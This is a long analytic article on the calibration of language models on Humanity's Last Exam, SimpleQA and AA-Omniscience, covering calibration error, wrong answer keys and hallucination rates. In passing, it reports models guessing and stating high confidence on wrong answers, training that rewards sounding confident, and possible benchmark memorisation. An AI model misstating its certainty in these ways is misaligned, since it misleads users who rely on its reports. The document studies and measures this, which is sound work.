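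The repairs by Zhai and colleagues give a rough estimate of what a faultless model would score on the text-only questions in the original HLE. If it failed every question that they changed, it would score 74%. But the seven models answered some of those questions correctly before the repairs, between 17% and 40% as many as they did afterward. If the same range applied to a faultless model, it would score between 78% and 84%. These estimates treat the uncertain questions as sound. If a fifth of them also had wrong keys, the score would be 5 or 6 points lower.

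### Correcting a reported error

If wrong keys are equally common at every level of confidence, an evaluator can correct each bin by dividing its measured accuracy by the noise ceiling:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy}}{1-w}$$

The evaluator then recomputes the gaps and combines them as usual. With a ceiling of 80%, the earlier example with 300 answers changes as follows:

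| Bin | Mean confidence | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 31.3% | 8.8 points |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 50.0% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 95% | 55% | 68.8% | 26.3 points |

The calibration error falls from 30.1 to 19.7 points. If a bin's corrected accuracy is well above 100%, the estimated ceiling is too low or the wrong keys are not evenly spread.

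Dividing each model's original accuracy by 0.8, a single ceiling for all models, predicts its accuracy after HLE-Verified's repairs to within 2.5 points for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.2, the prediction is 41.7% and the actual accuracy was 43.3%. The correction is too small for the two weakest models, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, by 4 and 5 points. This is probably because the repaired questions were easier than the rest, so weaker models gained more from them than their overall accuracy would suggest.

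Uncertainty about the ceiling makes the corrected error uncertain too. If an audit of 200 questions estimates the ceiling at 80% ± 5.5 points, a measured accuracy of 72% could correspond to a true accuracy between 84% and 97%. A model with 90% confidence could be anywhere from 6 points overconfident to 7 points underconfident. Auditing 1,000 questions would reduce the ceiling's margin of error to about 2.5 points.

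When experts have checked every question, evaluators can regrade the answers instead of applying an average correction. They could also score models only on the 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues confirmed, but this would bring back a selection effect, because models' answers helped determine which questions the experts confirmed.

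## Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

The most accurate models of 2026 have calibration errors of 20 to 51 points on HLE, compared with 89 for GPT-4o. Most of this drop came from higher accuracy, though some models also became less confident.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports the first four results in the next table, and the rest are from Scale Labs' leaderboard. The dates show when each result was on that leaderboard. Entry 1 and Entry 2 are its two most accurate entries as of November 24, 2026, both from unidentified models. They scored higher than the best result there on May 1, so they were probably added after that date.

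| Model | Listed by | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error ÷ (100 − accuracy) | Accuracy + error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (history) | Aug 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 0.91 | 92 |
| o1 (history) | Aug 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 0.90 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (history) | Aug 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 0.92 | 94 |
| GPT-5 (history) | Aug 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 0.67 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 0.70 | 80 |
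| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 0.74 | 83 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 0.84 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 0.68 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 0.95 | 97 |
| Entry 2 | Nov 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 0.37 | 67 |
| Entry 1 | Nov 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 0.86 | 94 |

Developers have since released newer models than any of those named, even the ones from May 2026, so the table has no identified result for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 models.

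### Comparing each error with constant certainty

A model that gives 100% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 100 minus its accuracy. Dividing a model's actual error by this number shows how far it is from constant certainty:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{calibration error}}{100-\text{accuracy}}$$

For GPT-4o, this ratio is 89 divided by 97.3, or 0.91. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is 38 points lower, but its ratio is higher, at 0.95. Both models' calibration errors are nearly as large as if they had given 100% confidence for every answer, so the lower error is not evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at judging which of its answers are correct. Its ratio is the highest of the 53 entries with a calibration error, although rounding could make it equal to that of one older entry at 0.94.

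Relative to constant certainty, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro did about equally well, with ratios of 0.67 and 0.68, though their calibration errors are 12 points apart. Entry 2 has a much lower ratio, 0.37.

Small differences between ratios mean little. Because the leaderboard rounds errors to whole points, each ratio could be off by about 0.01. Chance in the choice of questions adds uncertainty of about 0.01 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 0.02 for Entry 2, assuming their confidence values stay fixed. A model's listed results can also change over time. In February 2026, Scale Labs listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an accuracy of 45.90% and an error of 50 points. By May, the figures were 46.44% and 51, which raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95.

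A model that always gave 100% confidence would get a ratio of about 0.98 instead of 1 if HLE's scoring script leaves out the most confident group of answers, as a published copy of the code does. A model can also do worse than constant certainty. Model C from the first section would get a ratio of 2, because its calibration error was 40 points at 80% accuracy.

The ratio also depends somewhat on accuracy. Suppose a model always gives 95% confidence, however hard the questions are:

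| Accuracy | Calibration error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92 | 0.95 |
| 55% | 40 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.50 |

The ratio can therefore fall just because accuracy rises, especially once a model gets most questions right. At the accuracies in the main table, this effect is too small to explain the lowest ratios. If GPT-5.4 Pro had given 92% confidence on every question, its ratio would have been 0.86 instead of 0.68.

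### What accuracy explains

A model's accuracy plus its calibration error gives an upper limit on its mean confidence, because the RMS error is never smaller than overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy). The limit holds exactly only if the calculation includes every answer. The sum can also serve as a rough estimate, since it was within 3 points of the actual mean confidence for the four OpenAI models for which Han and colleagues published that figure.

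With this estimate, the fall in calibration error since GPT-4o has two parts. One is the rise in accuracy. The other is the change in confidence, which is negative where confidence seems to have risen:

| From GPT-4o to | Fall in error | Due to accuracy | Due to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42 | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 51 | 42 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 44 | −6 |
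| Entry 1 | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Entry 2 | 69 | 44 | 25 |

Entry 1 has a much lower calibration error than GPT-4o only because it gets 20 times as many questions right. Its confidence seems to be at least as high as GPT-4o's. The largest change in confidence among the named models was the drop with GPT-5, and nearly half of that drop seems to have been reversed with GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro still has a lower error than GPT-5 because its accuracy is 19 points higher, while its estimated confidence is only 7 points higher.

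The estimate is least reliable for Entry 2. If Entry 2 was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, its mean confidence could be as low as its accuracy, 46.5%, and the table would understate the difference between its confidence and GPT-4o's.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from models having seen the public questions. The organisers keep a set of private questions to check for this, but Scale Labs reports no results on them. If a model had memorised some answers and gave them with 100% confidence, its accuracy would rise and its calibration error would fall, but its ratio would not improve.

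### Differences between developers

The ratios follow a different course at each of the three developers with the most results:

| Developer | Ratios from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 0.91, o1 0.90, o3 0.43, GPT-5 0.67, GPT-5 Pro 0.72, GPT-5.4 Pro 0.68 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.88, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.81, Claude Opus 4.1 0.80, Claude Opus 4.6 0.70, Claude Opus 4.7 0.74 |
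| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.92, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.95 |

OpenAI's ratio fell sharply between o1 and o3, then rose and has stayed near 0.7. Anthropic's fell more gradually, although its list mixes the mid-sized Sonnet models with the larger Opus ones. Google's did not fall, even as accuracy rose from under 5% to 46%.

Accuracy on HLE therefore does not explain how confident a model is. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 20% and 22% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 34 and 72 points. Reasoning before answering is not enough to make a model well calibrated either, since o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason and have ratios of 0.90 or more. The most likely cause is a difference in how the companies train their models to express confidence. Testing this would require comparing versions of the same model before and after that training.

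Results from other testers show the same pattern. Before the corrections in HLE-Verified, Gemini 3 Pro had a ratio of 0.93 on the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 had 0.67 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.66. After the corrections, the ratios were 0.94, 0.63 and 0.60. The ratio changed by no more than about 0.05 for any of the seven models compared, so faulty questions do not explain why Google's models have a higher ratio than OpenAI's.

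Across the whole leaderboard, lower confidence is more common among the stronger models. Only one of the 22 entries with an accuracy below 10% has a ratio under 0.75, compared with 16 of the 31 more accurate entries that list a calibration error. Many of these 31 are versions of the same few models, so they are not independent evidence of a general trend.

### Is the lowest error a sign of self-knowledge?

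Entry 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, so accuracy cannot explain the 31-point difference between their calibration errors. Entry 2's stated confidence must have been much closer to its accuracy overall. But this could be the result of lower confidence on every question, without being any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Two hypothetical models show why the published figures cannot settle this. Both get 46.5% of the questions right, with a mean confidence of 66.5% and a calibration error of 20 points:

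- Model K gives 66.5% confidence on every question. Its AUROC is 0.50, so its confidence doesn't help a user find the errors.
- Model L gives 90% on half the questions and gets 70% of them right, then gives 43% on the other half and gets 23% right. Its AUROC is 0.74.

They have the same ratio, 0.37. An evaluator would need Entry 2's confidence and grade on each question to tell which of them it resembles.

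o3 is a precedent for the less favourable explanation. It had the lowest calibration error in the August 7, 2025 version of Scale Labs' leaderboard, even though Han and colleagues found no strong relation between its confidence and its accuracy. Entry 2 has a lower ratio than o3 and more than twice the accuracy, so it may be different, but the leaderboard doesn't report discrimination for either.

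Entry 2's accuracy of 46.50% is also odd. On a test with 2,500 questions, each right answer adds 0.04 points, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.04. This is true of 53 of the 55 entries on Scale Labs' leaderboard, but not of Entry 2. Its margin of error, ±2.00 points, is slightly too wide for 2,500 questions and would fit about 2,390.

Someone may have rounded both figures to one decimal place, or the score may omit about 110 questions, for example because the model declined to answer them. If the usual rule had counted those questions as wrong answers with 100% confidence, Entry 2's accuracy would be about 44% and its calibration error about 29 points. Its ratio would rise to 0.52, still well below that of any other recent model in the main table.

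Wrong answer keys could account for part of the remaining error. HLE's organisers had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and after the second round estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. A sample that size has a margin of error of about 5 points. If all the disputed answers were wrong and no model matched them, they would add about 8 points to Entry 2's overconfidence and 10 to Entry 1's. This could be a large part of Entry 2's error of 20, but only about a quarter of Entry 1's 39.

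### Tools, images, graders and refusals

Published HLE scores come from several set-ups, and a ratio that combines scores from different set-ups can be misleading. Tools such as web search make the largest difference. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, even though HLE's organisers had removed questions whose answers were easy to find online.

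If that model's calibration error without tools were 35 points, its ratio would be 0.81. But someone who combined that error with the model's accuracy with tools would get 0.99, and would conclude that the model was almost always certain. Scale Labs excludes results with tools, so Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects them separately.

Tools also complicate grading. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for transcripts in which the model seemed to have found an answer on such a site, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but a calibration calculation would then treat an answer the model had good reason to be sure of as a confident error.

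About 14% of HLE's questions require an image, and models that cannot process images are tested only on the rest. The four screening models in the Nature paper had nearly the same average calibration error on the full test (86 points) as on the text-only questions (85.5). The difference could be larger for newer models if they are much better at one kind of question than the other.

Text-only results can also appear in the main ranking. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is listed there with an accuracy of 24.37%, the only figure besides Entry 2's that is not a multiple of 0.04. Its margin of error is consistent with about 2,160 questions. There are 2,158 questions without images, and 526 right answers out of 2,158 would give 24.37%. The model's calibration error of 67 points is therefore probably a text-only result.

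Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses the same 2,158 questions with its own grader and reports only accuracy. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, close to Entry 1's 54.8%. This does not establish that Entry 1 is Claude Opus 5, because two scores from different questions and graders could easily agree by chance.

Refusals have become a further obstacle. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of the HLE questions in Artificial Analysis' test and still scored 53%. Under HLE's rule for refusals without a percentage, these refusals alone would give a calibration error of 30 points, even if the model were perfectly calibrated on all the other questions.

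Artificial Analysis also gives a score of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. A calibration error measured on that set-up would depend on the confidence of both models, so improving either one could change the error.

The documents that developers publish with new models often include HLE accuracy but seldom calibration results, so they are unlikely to fill the gaps in the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a leaderboard accuracy of 46.12% but no calibration error, the one number still needed to compare it directly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Entry 2.

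### HLE-Diamond

Current models have HLE accuracy scores mainly on HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions from September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, 80.2%:

| Model | Accuracy on HLE-Diamond | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% | 19.8 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 72.2% | 27.8 points |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 71.3% | 28.7 points |
| Qwen4-Max | 44.9% | 55.1 points |
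| MiniMax M4 | 43.7% | 56.3 points |

In October 2026, the top three scores on Scale Labs' own HLE-Diamond list were 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2%, the last from Gemini 4 Argon. The higher scores in the table come at least partly from newer models, but a different grader, prompt or amount of reasoning may also have raised them. The rise from 60.6% to 80.2% therefore doesn't reliably measure progress between October and November.

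None of these scores comes with a calibration error. The evaluators may have recorded the data needed to calculate one, because HLE's standard prompt requires a confidence percentage with every answer. Claude Fable 5.2 got about 198 questions wrong, enough for a useful estimate of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Chance would matter more than on the original test. A perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an error of about 4 points and a ratio of 0.20, using the usual groups of 100 answers. On the full HLE, one with Entry 2's accuracy would have a ratio of only 0.09. Evaluators would need to correct for this before comparing ratios from the two tests.

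Comparing the calibration errors directly would be even more misleading. If Claude Fable 5.2 were as close to constant certainty as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a ratio of 0.95, its error on HLE-Diamond would be 19 points, lower than the 20 points of Entry 2, the best-calibrated entry on the original test.

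## Calibration on short factual questions: SimpleQA and its successors

HLE tests both knowledge and reasoning, so a wrong answer may come from a missing fact or a faulty argument. SimpleQA tests almost only knowledge. Each of its 4,326 questions asks for one short fact, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

### How SimpleQA works

Human annotators wrote the questions and linked each answer to a web page that supports it. They saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one of the four was wrong. This rule is much looser than HLE's, but selecting for wrong answers still makes models look somewhat more overconfident. A second annotator answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped those on which the two disagreed. A third annotator answered a sample of 1,000, from which Wei and colleagues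 estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These were some of the first results, with a last column that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
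| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 | −81.9 |

The F-score combines the share of all questions a model got right with the share of its attempted answers that were right. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions not attempted, it is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

Wei and colleagues point out that this score still rewards guessing, because a model that is at least 50% sure of an answer always raises its expected score by giving it. The exact threshold is usually lower. Attempting another question adds 1 to the denominator whether or not the answer is right, and 2 to the numerator if it is right, so a guess raises the expected score when its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, that threshold is about 19%.

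### Stated confidence and answer frequency

Wei and colleagues measured the calibration of four OpenAI models in two ways. Their results are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced all four and they published only curves, without numerical calibration errors.

To measure stated confidence, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 equal-width confidence ranges and plotted the accuracy in each. Accuracy rose with stated confidence for all the models but was well below it. o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini.

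For answer frequency, the researchers asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, a setting that lets the answers vary. They took the most common answer to each question and compared its frequency with its accuracy, this time in 30 groups of equal size. Accuracy again rose with frequency. o1-preview was the best calibrated, with an accuracy roughly equal to its answer frequency, and the paper again puts GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) instead puts GPT-4o ahead of o1-mini. Both could be true, but neither source ranks all four models.

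Wei and colleagues say the stated-confidence ranking supports earlier findings that larger models are better calibrated, but differences in accuracy could explain much of the ranking. GPT-4o and o1-preview answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and the two small models about 8%. If all four had given 90% confidence on every question, the larger models would still have been about 30 percentage points closer to the diagonal.

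### Why the two methods can disagree

Unlike the confidence stated in a single response, answer frequency shows how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts. Suppose a model picks a random date each time it is asked for someone's birthday. In 100 attempts, its most common answer would appear about three times, giving a frequency-based confidence of about 3%. Each response could still state 80% confidence, because the model generates it independently of the other 99.

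Training also affects the two measures differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Training tends to raise or lower the probabilities of a whole group of texts when doing so would improve the model's predictions. Answer frequency comes from these probabilities, which later training can distort. The paper reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Stated confidence also depends on putting the probability into words, which predicting text does not directly teach.

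The disagreement can go the other way as well, if a model repeats a misconception in all 100 attempts but states only 70% confidence.

The method of counting may also account for some of the difference, and for part of o1-preview's good result. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by exact text, so "23 November 2018" and "November 23, 2018" would count as different answers. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. If a model gives the same date in 80 of 100 attempts, but writes it one way 50 times and another way 30 times, its measured confidence is 50% rather than 80%. If such answers are right half the time, the model looks perfectly calibrated when it is 30 points overconfident.

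### Calibration errors of 63 to 81 points

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, published calibration errors on SimpleQA for nine models, using stated confidence and ten bins of equal width. Each model answered the questions twice, first freely and then as multiple choice, with the right answer among three wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had written. The errors below are ECEs in percentage points:

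| Model | Accuracy, free | ECE, free | Accuracy, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 45.0 | 73.4% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 61.2 | 65.4% | 16.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 63.1 | 50.3% | 28.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.6% | 68.0 | 51.7% | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 75.0 | 47.4% | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 76.0 | 55.8% | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 79.9 | 45.6% | 36.7 |
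| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 79.9 | 44.6% | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 81.0 | 44.0% | 36.1 |

Others have quoted a range from this table without its context. tianpan.co's *The Calibration Gap* (2026) states that ECE on SimpleQA runs from 0.631 to 0.810 "across major models". Those are the values for Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3 8B. The range covers exactly the six non-OpenAI models and leaves out GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the two most accurate models in the comparison. Several of the six are small models that were never among the leading ones, so the range is weak evidence about frontier models, even those of 2025.

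Differences in accuracy also explain much of the range in ECE. A model that always reported 100% confidence would have an ECE of 93 points at Llama 4 Scout's accuracy and 65 points at GPT-4o's. Each model's actual ECE is about 70% of that value, so by this measure they were about equally overconfident, even though their ECEs are 18 points apart.

Chhikara concludes that showing a model several options can substantially reduce miscalibration. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that the questions became easier while confidence stayed about the same. For GPT-4o, the upper limit on mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was 80% on free answers and 77% on multiple choice, and for GPT-4-turbo it was 82% on both. This limit moved by at most 9 points for any of the nine models, and for Llama 4 Scout it went up. Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, partly because a random guess among four options is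 right 25% of the time.

GPT-4o's ECE of 3.7 points is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model with the same accuracy would get the same ECE by giving 77% confidence on every question.

On TriviaQA, an older and easier set of questions, GPT-4o's ECE rose from 7.1 to 8.3 points when it saw the options, even though its accuracy rose to 95.6%. Overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 of the 8.3 points, because GPT-4o got only 4.4% of the questions wrong. At least 3.9 points must come from answers on which it was underconfident, so Chhikara's suggestion that the options inflated its confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

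Someone with a real question can't use multiple choice, since it requires a list known to contain the right answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes a method in which the model supplies the alternatives itself. It is based on the idea that a model is suggestible about claims it knows little about, so it gives high confidence to whichever answer it is asked to rate. In the paper's tests, models were more suggestible on claims where their accuracy was lower.

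Large calibration errors also occur in models newer than those of 2024 and early 2025. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, tested four such models on four sets of questions and reported an ECE of 72.6 points for Kimi K2 at 23.3% accuracy. That is about 95% of the ECE the model would have at the same accuracy if it always claimed complete certainty. The result falls within the range of 63 to 81 points, but it should not be combined with Chhikara's figures because it comes from a different study.

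### Search tools and SimpleQA Verified

Search tools have made SimpleQA nearly useless for testing models that can use them. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect scores on its version of the test when models have tools. A researcher quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web, give a perfect answer and be perfectly calibrated. To expose overconfidence, the researchers instead asked about future events and the meaning of hand-drawn pictures.

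The test still shows how well a model remembers facts when it has no tools, but the original questions had several faults. For example, 119 of them asked when Colombian towns were founded. A model that is weak on this topic will make many related errors, so the usual margin of error, which assumes independent questions, is too narrow.

Haas and colleagues, at Google, reduced SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000. They first removed questions that shared a source page, which left 3,095, and then near-duplicates, which left 2,664. Dropping questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content left 1,855, and balancing the topics and answer types left 1,218. Checking for conflicting sources left 1,073. Finally, they removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly.

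Such choices changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score noticeably. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised it from 56.5 to 58.4, with no change in the questions. Removing the 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6, as expected if the model had answered nearly all of them correctly. If the model's confidence did not change, removing those questions would by itself make it look about 3 points more overconfident.

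The researchers also changed how they grade some hedged answers. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as incorrect under the original grading instructions but as not attempted under the new ones, so a model could appear to make fewer errors without answering differently.

The scores below are from September 2025, and developers have since released newer models than any of these. The models had no tools:

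| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 42.8% |

Claude Opus 4 was right about as often as GPT-5 when it answered, but it answered far fewer questions. Its accuracy of 19.2% doesn't show how much it knew, because it might have got some of the other questions right by guessing. Haas and colleagues did not collect the models' stated confidence, so the results show how willing each model was to answer, but calibration error can't be calculated from them.

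*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another test of recall without search, FACTS Parametric. Its questions cover topics that many users ask about, and every answer must appear in Wikipedia. A model has therefore probably seen the fact in training, so a wrong answer usually means the model failed to learn or recall it. The test also includes only questions that were hard for models, so it has the same selection problem as SimpleQA.

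### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of factual knowledge that the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis built around the choice between answering and declining. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

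A grading model sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not answered ($a$). The main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Since a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the first 36 models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

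The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

In fall 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%.

These differences matter to users. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each got half the questions right and gave no partial answers, about 63% of Astra's answers would be right, compared with 96% of Argon's. But this does not mean that Argon is better calibrated, as three hypothetical models show. Each gets 100 questions:

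- Model M is 90% confident on 40 questions and gets 36 right. It is 10% confident on the other 60 and gets 6 right. It answers everything.
- Model N has the same knowledge and the same confidence as Model M, but declines whenever it is less than 50% sure.
- Model P answers 40 questions with 99% confidence, gets 20 right and declines the rest.

| | Model M | Model N | Model P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 42 | 36 | 20 |
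| Wrong | 58 | 4 | 20 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 6% | 25% |
| Omniscience Index | −16 | 32 | 0 |
| Calibration error on answers given | 0 points | 0 points | 49 points |

Models M and N are equally well calibrated, but M's hallucination rate is at the high end of the scale and N's is at the low end. Model P is badly calibrated and still has a much lower rate than Model M. The rate depends mostly on how sure a model has to be before it answers, which a developer can change without improving the model's self-knowledge.

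The test's first results, from November 2025, show a similar pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but these figures imply that only about 42% of its full answers were right, compared with about 44% of GPT-5's.

Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. For the reasons above, this doesn't show whether larger models are better or worse calibrated. To measure calibration, an evaluator could ask for a confidence percentage with every answer, including a best guess on questions the model would otherwise decline.

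### Does grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes hallucination to the way most tests award points. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the best strategy is always to answer. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examines, including GPQA and HLE, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

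SimpleQA's first results show that the grading method can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it also gave far more wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, GPT-4o scores lower once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.38 points.

The paper's remedy is to add a penalty to existing tests and state it in the instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected gain from giving it is

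$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives the middle penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) An evaluator could run the same test at several thresholds and see whether the model's answers are right often enough at each one. This would test calibration through the model's choices, without asking for a percentage. AA-Omniscience is only a partial version of this, because its prompt discourages wrong answers but doesn't state how much they cost.

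The main reply is that a penalty helps only if the model can tell when it is guessing. The incentive explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it then states 80% confidence. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on answers that are right 35% of the time, roughly as GPT-4o did on SimpleQA. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The model's stated confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, so it would still answer, but it would lose an average of 1.6 points each time. The penalty would therefore lower its score without changing its behaviour.

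A defender of the argument can answer that the score would then give developers a reason to train the model differently. There is some evidence that such training works. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But this shows that a developer can fix the incentive in its own training without waiting for public tests to change. The fall 2026 hallucination rates also suggest this, because they range from 4% to 59% even though all the leading developers compete on much the same right-or-wrong tests.

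Grading is also unlikely to be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading and adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones. A model trained on their ratings would learn to sound confident even if every public test penalised errors. The grading argument is therefore a convincing explanation of why models seldom decline to answer, but a much weaker explanation of their poor calibration.

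### Missing facts and flawed derivations

A model may be better at recognising that it lacks a fact than at noticing a mistake in its own reasoning. When it doesn't know a fact such as a birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, and the low probability of each date is a sign that it doesn't know. A flawed derivation may leave no such sign, because each step, including the conclusion, can look reasonable given the steps before it. The model has to check its work with the same abilities that produced it, and it may repeat the mistake on a new attempt.

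*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports two small tests of DeepSeek-V3. The model gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. It was also asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1. One of those two answers must have come up at least five times, so measuring confidence by how often the model repeats an answer would give at least 50% confidence in a wrong count. For the birthday, the same measure would give one in three, and probably less with more attempts. The counting error came from a poor method rather than a missing fact, since DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly by spelling the word out letter by letter before it answers.

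The birthday example also shows the limits of this kind of recognition. The model was instructed to answer only if it knew the date, but it answered all three times. Its uncertainty was visible when the responses were compared but had no effect on any individual response.

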